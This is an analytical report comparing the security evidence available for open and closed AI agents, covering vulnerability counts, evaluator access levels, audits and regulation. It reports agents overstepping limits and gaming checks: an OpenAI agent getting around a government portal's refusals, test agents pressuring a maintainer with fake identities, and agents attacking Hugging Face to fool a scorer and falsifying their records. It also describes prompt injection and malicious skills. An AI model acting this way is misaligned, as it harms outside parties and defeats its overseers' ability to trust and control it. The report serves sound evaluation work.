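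At least one of the seven open agents had a serious published flaw before the Index's cutoff of 31 December 2025. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), a CVE entry from 19 December, describes a flaw in the workflow platform n8n and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Four days later, Paganini's *Critical n8n flaw could enable arbitrary code execution* (2025) explained that someone with an n8n account could use the flaw to run their own code. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

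The flaw may be missing from the Index because Staufer and colleagues sent out their draft entries a week before MITRE published the record. They may also have regarded it as a flaw in n8n's workflow software rather than in its agents. This one case doesn't show how many of the other six open agents had public advisories by the cutoff, but it does show that the Index's list isn't a full security record.

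### OpenClaw's record

The great deal of attention that OpenClaw, an open agent, attracted led to many security advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73, about 4 a day, came from a coordinated audit that lasted until 16 February. Researchers added 150 more by the end of that month, or about 12 or 13 a day, and 247 between March and mid-April, or about 5 a day.

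A threefold jump within two weeks more likely reflects more people looking for vulnerabilities than a sudden drop in code quality. OpenClaw had passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January. Suwansathit and colleagues write that this made it an unusually visible target before it had a mature process for handling reports. Researchers were already filing the next advisories while the project was still patching the first ones.

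Even for OpenClaw, a single open project, the total number of flaws varies by source. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, notes that trackers group flaws by different rules. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines GitHub issues (reports from users and developers) and checks by hand whether each describes a concrete security problem.

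| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *ASTELD* | CVE entries in the first five months after OpenClaw became popular | More than 10 |
| *ASTELD* | Advisories in public trackers over the same period | More than 100 |
| *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* | GitHub issues labelled as security-related | 358 |
| *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* | Those that survived a manual check | 180 |
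| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories from 31 January to 15 April | 470 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The project's own GitHub advisories from 31 January to 15 May | 602 |

Someone could therefore describe OpenClaw as having a dozen known flaws or six hundred. Comparing a closed agent's CVE entries with an open agent's GitHub advisories would make the open agent look far worse even if the two agents were identical.

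Many of the advisories also share a cause. Suwansathit and colleagues trace 77 of them to the part of OpenClaw that determines which commands may run. It identified commands by their text, and researchers found many ways to write a forbidden command so that the check didn't recognise it. Another 119 concern the connections to messaging apps. OpenClaw has separate code for each of the 15 apps it supports, and the code repeatedly relied on details that senders could change to determine which senders were trusted. A strict count would reduce these almost two hundred advisories to a few design errors.

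Advisories cover faults in the harness much better than the model's behaviour. Only 11 of the 470 advisories, or about 2%, concern the material the model reads, where prompt injection takes place. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, malicious instructions hidden in that material succeeded against OpenClaw 18% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. Prompt injection has no single line of faulty code for a developer to patch and announce, so a weakness that affects many runs may barely appear in the record.

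OpenClaw users can also install add-ons called skills, which other people publish. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found more than 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that delivered malicious software through instructions to the model, which bypassed the harness's command checks. The risk comes from the open marketplace rather than from flaws in OpenClaw's own code, so closed agents that accept skills from strangers face it too.

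The danger to users also depends on how they set up the agent. *ASTELD* reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable over the internet, and that attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them (about 3%) through known flaws. Researchers can produce such estimates because users run OpenClaw on their own machines. The vendor of a hosted agent runs the software itself and can correct a setting for every customer at once.

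### When news of closed systems arrives late

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the site as having repeatedly refused the agent access before it found a way around the refusals. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

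Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from official documents. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and e-mailed the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days after discovering it. The government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it occurred. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

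The bzh.life report also mentions that one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, without anyone directing it there. The report doesn't give the dates on which Google discovered this or told the companies, so it doesn't show how long Google waited to tell them.

In both cases, the companies were running the agents themselves. OpenAI's agent lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, and Google's model was taking a test of its hacking skills. Neither case shows how often ChatGPT or Gemini does such things for ordinary customers. The Medicare case does show that a closed developer can know about a serious incident for a month while the public record contains nothing about it, so a comparison of incident lists in August would have missed it.

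Openness may improve the record of flaws more than the record of incidents. OpenAI could search its own logs weeks later and discover what its agent had done. The maintainers of OpenClaw have no such logs, because the agent runs on other people's computers. If the agent breaks into a website for a user, the maintainers may never hear of it unless the user or the website's owner tells them. A closed vendor may therefore learn of more of its incidents than an open project does, but publish a smaller share of the ones it knows about.

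### The older debate about open software

Long before there were AI agents, supporters of open-source software said that more readers would find more flaws, and opponents replied that attackers could read the code too. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. He later explained the argument and its limits in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

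He begins with a large program that people test at random. If each test triggers bug *i* at rate *Eᵢ*, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*). Testers tend to find the most easily triggered bugs first, and the developers remove them, so the rarer ones remain. After long testing, the program's total failure rate is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

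Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and only the attackers lack it, the attackers trigger failures at the lower rate of *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers lacked the code as well, their *t* tests achieved only as much as *t*/λ tests with it. The failure rate is then

*K* / (λ × *t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

which is the same as for the open program. With λ = 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the code are worth only 2,000 hours with it. More bugs survive, but attackers also take five times as long to find each one.

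The same formula implies that two equally secure programs can have different public records. The number of bugs testers have found grows with the logarithm of effective testing time, so the open program's total is higher by *K* ln λ. If *K* is 20 and λ is 5, testers will have found about 32 more bugs in the open program, even though attackers need the same time to break into either program.

Anderson argues that the tens of thousands of outside users who try an early release soon do far more testing than a closed vendor's few staff, even if the staff, who can read the code, each work more efficiently. This may be less true now, because a vendor that keeps automated scanners running on its own code might do more testing with the source than all outsiders do without it. Its closed agent would then be harder to attack than the equivalent open one.

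Anderson didn't claim that real systems are equal. He thought his result was useful because it shows which of its conditions don't hold in practice. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to find its flaws. He inferred that the two must differ in code quality or in how effectively they were tested.

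Studies of ordinary software don't show that either open-source or closed-source software is clearly more secure. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared published vulnerabilities in 17 software packages. In half of the cases, vulnerabilities were disclosed more often in the open software, and in the rest there was no difference. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly. More frequent disclosure could mean that the open packages had more flaws or that people found and published a larger share of them, and the data don't show which.

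Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what happens after a flaw becomes known. According to LinuxInsider, he found that attackers were more likely to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that the attacks spread sooner and reached more targets. This is compatible with Schryen's results, because equally severe flaws can differ in how quickly attackers learn to exploit them.

The debate has since carried over to AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) quotes CISA's view that most security experts think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. That view is about tools such as scanners, and it doesn't settle whether the same is true of publishing an assistant with access to its user's e-mail and files.

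### Which conditions hold for agents

Anderson's result holds only if there are many independent bugs, people discover them at random, developers fix them immediately, and everyone uses the same definition of a bug. OpenClaw has many bugs, but the advisories with shared causes show that they are not independent. Once researchers knew that OpenClaw's command check relied on the text of a command, they could look for further ways past it.

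Anderson describes how banks used special processors for many years to protect the PINs of cash cards, while few people outside the industry examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective. A closed agent with no published flaws may be well built, or it may have flaws that outsiders haven't yet looked for.

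Which vulnerabilities get discovered depends on where researchers look, as their rush to OpenClaw shows. They also tend to focus on new code, where Anderson says experienced testers expect to find most bugs. Open and closed agents both change fast, so this affects both. With an open harness, though, outsiders can see which lines are new, which helps reviewers and attackers equally.

The requirement for immediate fixes is not met either. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* 43 of the 180 confirmed reports (24%) were still open when the data were collected. Even after a project publishes a fix, attackers can learn from the advisory where to look, and users remain exposed until they install the update. Anderson observed that most attacks over networks exploited flaws that already had a patch. The vendor of a hosted agent can update every customer's copy at the same moment.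 This advantage comes from hosting rather than secrecy, so a company that hosted an open-source agent would have it too.

The hardest requirement to meet for agents is a consistent definition of a bug. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action by an agent may be correct or a security violation, depending on who asked for it and why. A report that "the agent deleted a file" therefore doesn't establish a flaw by itself. The vendor of a closed agent can decide privately that a behaviour is intended and not count it as a bug, whereas open projects often debate this in public.

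Siu and colleagues also note that attackers may know the system prompts of open-source agents, which can make attacks easier to prepare. But most open harnesses call a closed model. Reading OpenClaw's code doesn't show how GPT or Claude works internally, so attackers and defenders have the same limited view of the model whether the harness is open or closed. Anderson's λ may therefore differ between two agents for harness flaws but be the same for model flaws.

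Some of these departures favour open agents and others favour closed ones. Slow updates harm people who install an open agent themselves, while lack of scrutiny harms users of a closed one. An evaluator therefore has no good reason to multiply a closed agent's count by a standard factor to make it comparable with an open agent's.

### Estimating the share found

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same version of an open agent without sharing results. One team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. Together, the teams have found 20 + 24 − 12 = 32 of them, or 80%, as in the hypothetical open agent above.

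Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice. It assumes that every flaw is about equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will probably find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 40 is better treated as a minimum. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, and OpenClaw's advisories show that this is difficult.

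Outsiders can do this for a pinned version of any open harness. For a closed agent, they would need the vendor's private list of flaws, including those it fixed without announcing them, to see how many of their own discoveries were already on it. A vendor is unlikely to publish that list but might show it to an evaluator who agrees to keep the details confidential.

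## What evaluators with special access can show

Vendors already give some evaluators special access, meaning access beyond the public product that a developer grants by agreement or because a law requires it. These evaluators may be able to switch off a safety filter, read a model's full reasoning or search the company's logs. Ordinary customers of a hosted agent can do none of this, so special access might supply some of the evidence that is otherwise missing for closed agents.

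### Three levels of access

"Pre-release access" may mean anything from a few days of queries to weeks of work on a model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access ranges from black-box queries to full white-box access. Grey-box access falls between them and gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data. Model information covers the training data, deployment settings, the company's own tests and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in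 the levels below it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including a version without refusal training; its raw reasoning; safety classifiers on or off; the system prompt; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious flaws |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning; word probabilities; classifier responses; a detailed account of the company's test methods; at least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
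| AL3 | Activations and gradients (the model's internal values and training signals); the classifiers themselves; full internal test reports; the design of the harness; more than 20 business days | Whether the model hides abilities, and whether the company reported its own results correctly |

Each level helps evaluators avoid particular mistakes, which may be missing a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overstating one (a false positive). A customer who sees a model refuse a hacking task can't tell whether it could have done the task. An AL1 evaluator can try the version without refusal training and read its reasoning. At AL2, fine-tuning may bring out abilities that no prompt revealed. An AL3 evaluator can also search the activations for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

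Word probabilities reduce both kinds of error because they make estimates more precise. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 multiple-choice questions from a large pool, and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the pool and 10% on the other half. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error of the average score is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can remove the randomness in the answers, leaving only the variation between questions. The standard error then falls to √(0.16/100), or 4 points. Reaching that precision with sampled answers would take about 156 questions. The method helps less with agents, because a harmful act may depend on hundreds of steps and each probability covers only the next word.

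Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they caution that a company may follow best practice and still fall short of the Code. They also found no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

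Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is usually too little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo had reason to want more time because it worried that Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in the tests, might have recognised that it was being tested.

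The framework was designed for models and fits agents awkwardly. It includes the harness's design only at AL3, but anyone can read the harness of an open-source agent. Someone who downloads a fully open agent also has AL3 access to the model, though usually not the training data or the developer's internal test reports. If an open harness calls a closed model, they can read the whole harness but have less than AL1 access to the model.

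### UK tests with the filters off

AISI, a government body, has agreements that let it test models with their safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking.

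In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

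Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5, and one came from the 35 with Sol. None came from the 44 runs with the other five models. These fractions are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

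A customer couldn't have found this out, because the classifiers in the public product would probably have stopped many of the actions. But as OpenAI (2026) points out, tests with lowered safeguards don't show how its public products ordinarily behave. AISI also ran its agents in its own test environment, so the 10 runs are evidence about two models and only indirect evidence about Claude Code or Codex.

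Anthropic and OpenAI decided whether AISI could have the models without classifiers, but AISI ran the agents on its own systems and kept its own logs, so it didn't depend on the companies to learn what had happened. It was also reporting on its own mistake. Nobody was watching the runs live, and AISI's security team noticed the incident only when unusual traffic left the network. AISI plans to have METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, review the incident.

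The public can check very little of this. AISI has published a technical report, but the tested configurations aren't for sale. AISI and GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, also removed what the agent had left there. This was sensible, but it took away traces that another researcher might have examined.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR has also worked inside OpenAI to investigate an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

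About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer could have observed them.

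The investigation also shows that findings can depend heavily on which records the company provides. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show what attackers did, but it can't reliably show how many agents read the messages and stayed out. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

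OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the team could state whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that none did except where noted. The team couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

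There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the analysis. The team admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

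Outsiders can read the report and the excerpts, but they can't repeat the analysis without the transcripts. OpenAI's account of the incident is only a partial cross-check, because the company drew on METR's work when writing it.

Six days was also little time for the most important questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents comes closer to allowing such an investigation. According to Anthropic, the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

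### Does special access put closed agents on a par with open ones?

On some questions, special access can let evaluators learn more about closed-source agents than about open-source ones. OpenAI had records of more than a thousand agents to give METR, and the maintainers of OpenClaw have nothing comparable. Large vendors also have safeguards that a small project lacks. METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could run that test on OpenClaw, because it has no such system.

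Open projects also often publish too little for others to reproduce their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research with some independence. Twenty of them (83%) had released their code, but only nine (38%) had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Readers could study how the other eleven open systems work but could not check their results.

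Special access is less useful when a finding is disputed, because outsiders can't check the evidence themselves. When Rombaut disagreed with Barbaste's team about whether Gemini CLI has a sandbox, anyone could check the code. But a reader who doubts METR's account of the Hugging Face attack can only ask METR or OpenAI.

Even evaluators with special access may see only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That report relies heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR's opinion is therefore better informed than an outsider's, but still rests partly on Anthropic's summary.

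Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment window was four weeks, so the findings don't cover models the companies built later.

Suppose OpenAI let an evaluator read the harness of ChatGPT Work for a day. The evaluator could establish whether a check in the code stops every deletion until the user approves it. The evaluator could then be as confident about that version as a reviewer can be about Codex CLI. Everyone else would have to decide how much to trust the word of someone OpenAI had chosen and might choose again.

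### Keeping both sides' secrets

Developers often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks, and evaluators have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict formally. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs to know. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

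*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to keep private (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅).

Developers typically want to keep model weights private, and evaluators can have the same concern about test questions. A developer who has seen the questions could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. But the developer also wants assurance that the evaluator isn't misusing its access, and the easiest check is to watch what the evaluator types, which reveals the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place on its servers.

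One remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model but let its owner see the whole audit.

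A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. In a demonstration discussed by Bucknall and colleagues, the evaluator could run only a benchmark but still learned the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. An agent would be even harder to test this way because it has to reach websites, files and other programs outside the enclave.

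Enclaves can also help with attestation, meaning proof that the system under test is the one customers use. The chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint of the tested system matches that of the public service, the two are running the same software. Bucknall and colleagues see such strong guarantees as a longer-term prospect, and suggest that companies could start by giving each model version an arbitrary identifying number. For an agent, the fingerprint would have to cover the harness, the system prompt, the classifiers and any router as well as the model. A vendor that edits a prompt every week would then produce a new fingerprint each time, and each new version would need another evaluation or an argument that the change was harmless.

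Companies also use "attestation" to mean a signed statement. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company that signs a false statement risks its reputation, but the evaluator has no technical way to check whether the statement is true.

A fully open agent avoids most of these difficulties. Evaluators can run it on their own machines, where the developer never sees the questions, and anyone can compute the fingerprint of a downloaded file. An open harness that calls a closed model still sends every test question to the vendor's servers.

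### Who would audit a volunteer project?

Anyone can audit public code without permission. A coordinated audit produced OpenClaw's first 73 security advisories, and a bank, a charitable foundation or a government could pay for another. The sponsor and the auditor would decide what to examine, and the maintainers couldn't remove anything from the report.

Funding is the harder part. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asks who will pay for evaluators' work and argues that evaluators need a viable business model. OpenAI could cover $400,000 of computing for METR within a few weeks, but a volunteer project has no such budget. A company that uses OpenClaw for free may see little reason to fund an audit that its competitors will also read.

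The maintainers of an open harness also can't grant access to the closed model behind it. Only OpenAI could let an auditor run OpenClaw on a GPT model with the classifiers off, or show the auditor its own logs. It might hesitate, because the results would partly reflect someone else's software but could still embarrass OpenAI. An evaluator such as AISI, which already has access to unfiltered models, would be well placed to test them with OpenClaw as the harness, if its agreements allowed it.

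With an open-weight model, an auditor can examine the whole agent without anyone's consent, but would still lack records of real use. Users could donate their logs, but those who volunteer may be more careful than the rest, and the donated logs might not include the worst incidents.

### Laws and pledges at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers apply to models, but the Act also lets the Commission's AI Office supervise systems, including agents, built on a general-purpose model when the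 same company provides both. This covers ChatGPT Work but not OpenClaw running on a GPT model.

From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to have outside audits. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a project that only writes a harness, and an auditor would look at a company's agents only as part of its wider safety practices.

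Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). These audits examine the developer and could include an agent, but the pledge doesn't call for a test of each product.

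Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to go further than this by embedding evaluators with access like an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's version. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

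Some security practitioners doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and predicts that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raised a concern about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

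OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may speak to |
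| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be published |

Assessors may receive source code, training data and monitoring records where an evaluation needs them, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics say this is still far less than an employee sees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded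 assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Staff may also be wary of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them publicly said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

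All four OpenAI assessments concern models, training and safeguards for internal use. Apollo and METR may learn a lot about how OpenAI's agents behave inside the company, and a model that misbehaves there could also misbehave in a product. But none of the four is meant to check the harness, settings and permission rules in the versions of ChatGPT Work and Codex that customers use.

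## Comparing an open and a closed agent on unequal evidence

People choosing between an open and a closed agent often have source code for one, the vendor's documents for the other, and gaps in what they know about both. How they treat those gaps can determine which agent they rate higher.

### Ten safeguards

Suppose an evaluator lists ten safeguards that a coding agent might have, such as a sandbox, approval before deletions and a block on reading password files. The evaluator reads the open agent's code and finds that it has six of them and lacks the other four. The closed agent's vendor says its product has five and lacks one, but has published nothing about the remaining four.

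| How the evaluator treats the four gaps | Open agent | Closed agent | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as absent | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Open |
| Leaves them out | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | Closed |
| Allows for either possibility | 6 of 10 | 5 to 9 of 10 | Undetermined |

Scoring undocumented items as absent treats missing information as a finding about the agent. Staufer and colleagues guarded against this by recording "None found" separately from "None", but a reader who only adds up the filled fields loses that distinction. Leaving undocumented items out of the score rewards silence, because a vendor that described one safeguard and published nothing else would score 100%.

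Evaluators should leave out safeguards that an agent doesn't need, and the AI Agent Index marks such fields "Not applicable". For example, AutoCodeRover's model has only read-only tools while it searches for a bug, so it doesn't need a prompt to confirm deletions at that stage. Marking the prompt as missing would penalise a safer design.

If the evaluator allows that each of the four unknown safeguards may be present or absent, the evidence doesn't settle which agent ranks higher. The closed agent trails if none is present, ties if exactly one is, and leads if two or more are.

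### Bounds and assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has developed this way of reasoning, called partial identification, since the late 1980s and set it out in his book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). He starts with what he can conclude from the data without further assumptions, which is often a range rather than a single value. For example, if 60% of people reply to a survey and half of those support a proposal, support in the whole group lies between 30%, if nobody who didn't reply supports it, and 70%, if all of them do.

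Researchers can then add assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. In the ten-safeguard example, a fairly weak assumption is that the closed agent has at least one of the four unknown safeguards. Its range is then 6 to 9, so it has at least as many safeguards as the open agent.

A stronger assumption is that each unknown safeguard has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the others. The closed agent then has a 69% chance of leading, a 25% chance of tying and a 6% chance of trailing. If each safeguard has a 10% chance instead, the closed agent has a 5% chance of leading and a 66% chance of trailing. The evaluator has no data on the right percentage, so either result would mostly reflect the evaluator's opinion of the vendor.

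The range of 5 to 9 also depends on the vendor having described its five safeguards truthfully. Özcan and colleagues warn that outsiders can't verify whether AI developers have put their published safety frameworks into practice, or whether the frameworks work, and the same caution applies to a list of safeguards. If the evaluator has confirmed only two of the five, perhaps by triggering them in an installed copy, the range widens to 2 to 9. The evaluator can still accept the vendor's statement that one safeguard is missing, because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness.

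In general, let *N* be the number of safeguards on the list, *v* the number that the evaluator has verified in the closed agent, and *a* the number known to be absent from it. The closed agent then has between *v* and *N* − *a* safeguards. If the open agent has *k*, the bounds settle the order in two situations:

- the closed agent leads if *v* > *k*;
- the open agent leads if *N* − *a* < *k*.

With *N* = 10 and *k* = 6, the closed agent leads for certain once seven of its safeguards are verified, and the open agent leads for certain once five safeguards are known to be missing from the closed agent. An evaluator who has already verified two safeguards in the closed agent and found one missing could stop after verifying five more or finding four more missing. Someone with special access to the harness might do that in a day without checking the whole list.

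The open agent's score can also be a range. If two of the ten safeguards are filters on the model provider's servers, an evaluator can't tell from the open harness's code whether they exist. Two of the four safeguards counted as absent would then be unknown, and the score would range from 6 to 8.

Unknowns that both agents share can cancel out. Suppose two agents call the same model, and the two unknown safeguards run on the provider's servers. One agent's harness has four of the remaining eight safeguards and the other's has five. The totals are 4 to 6 and 5 to 7. These ranges overlap, but the second agent still has one more safeguard than the first, because the provider's filters protect both equally. This reasoning fails if the provider treats its own product differently, as Anthropic did when it restricted subscription logins to Claude Code.

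### Safeguards of unequal value

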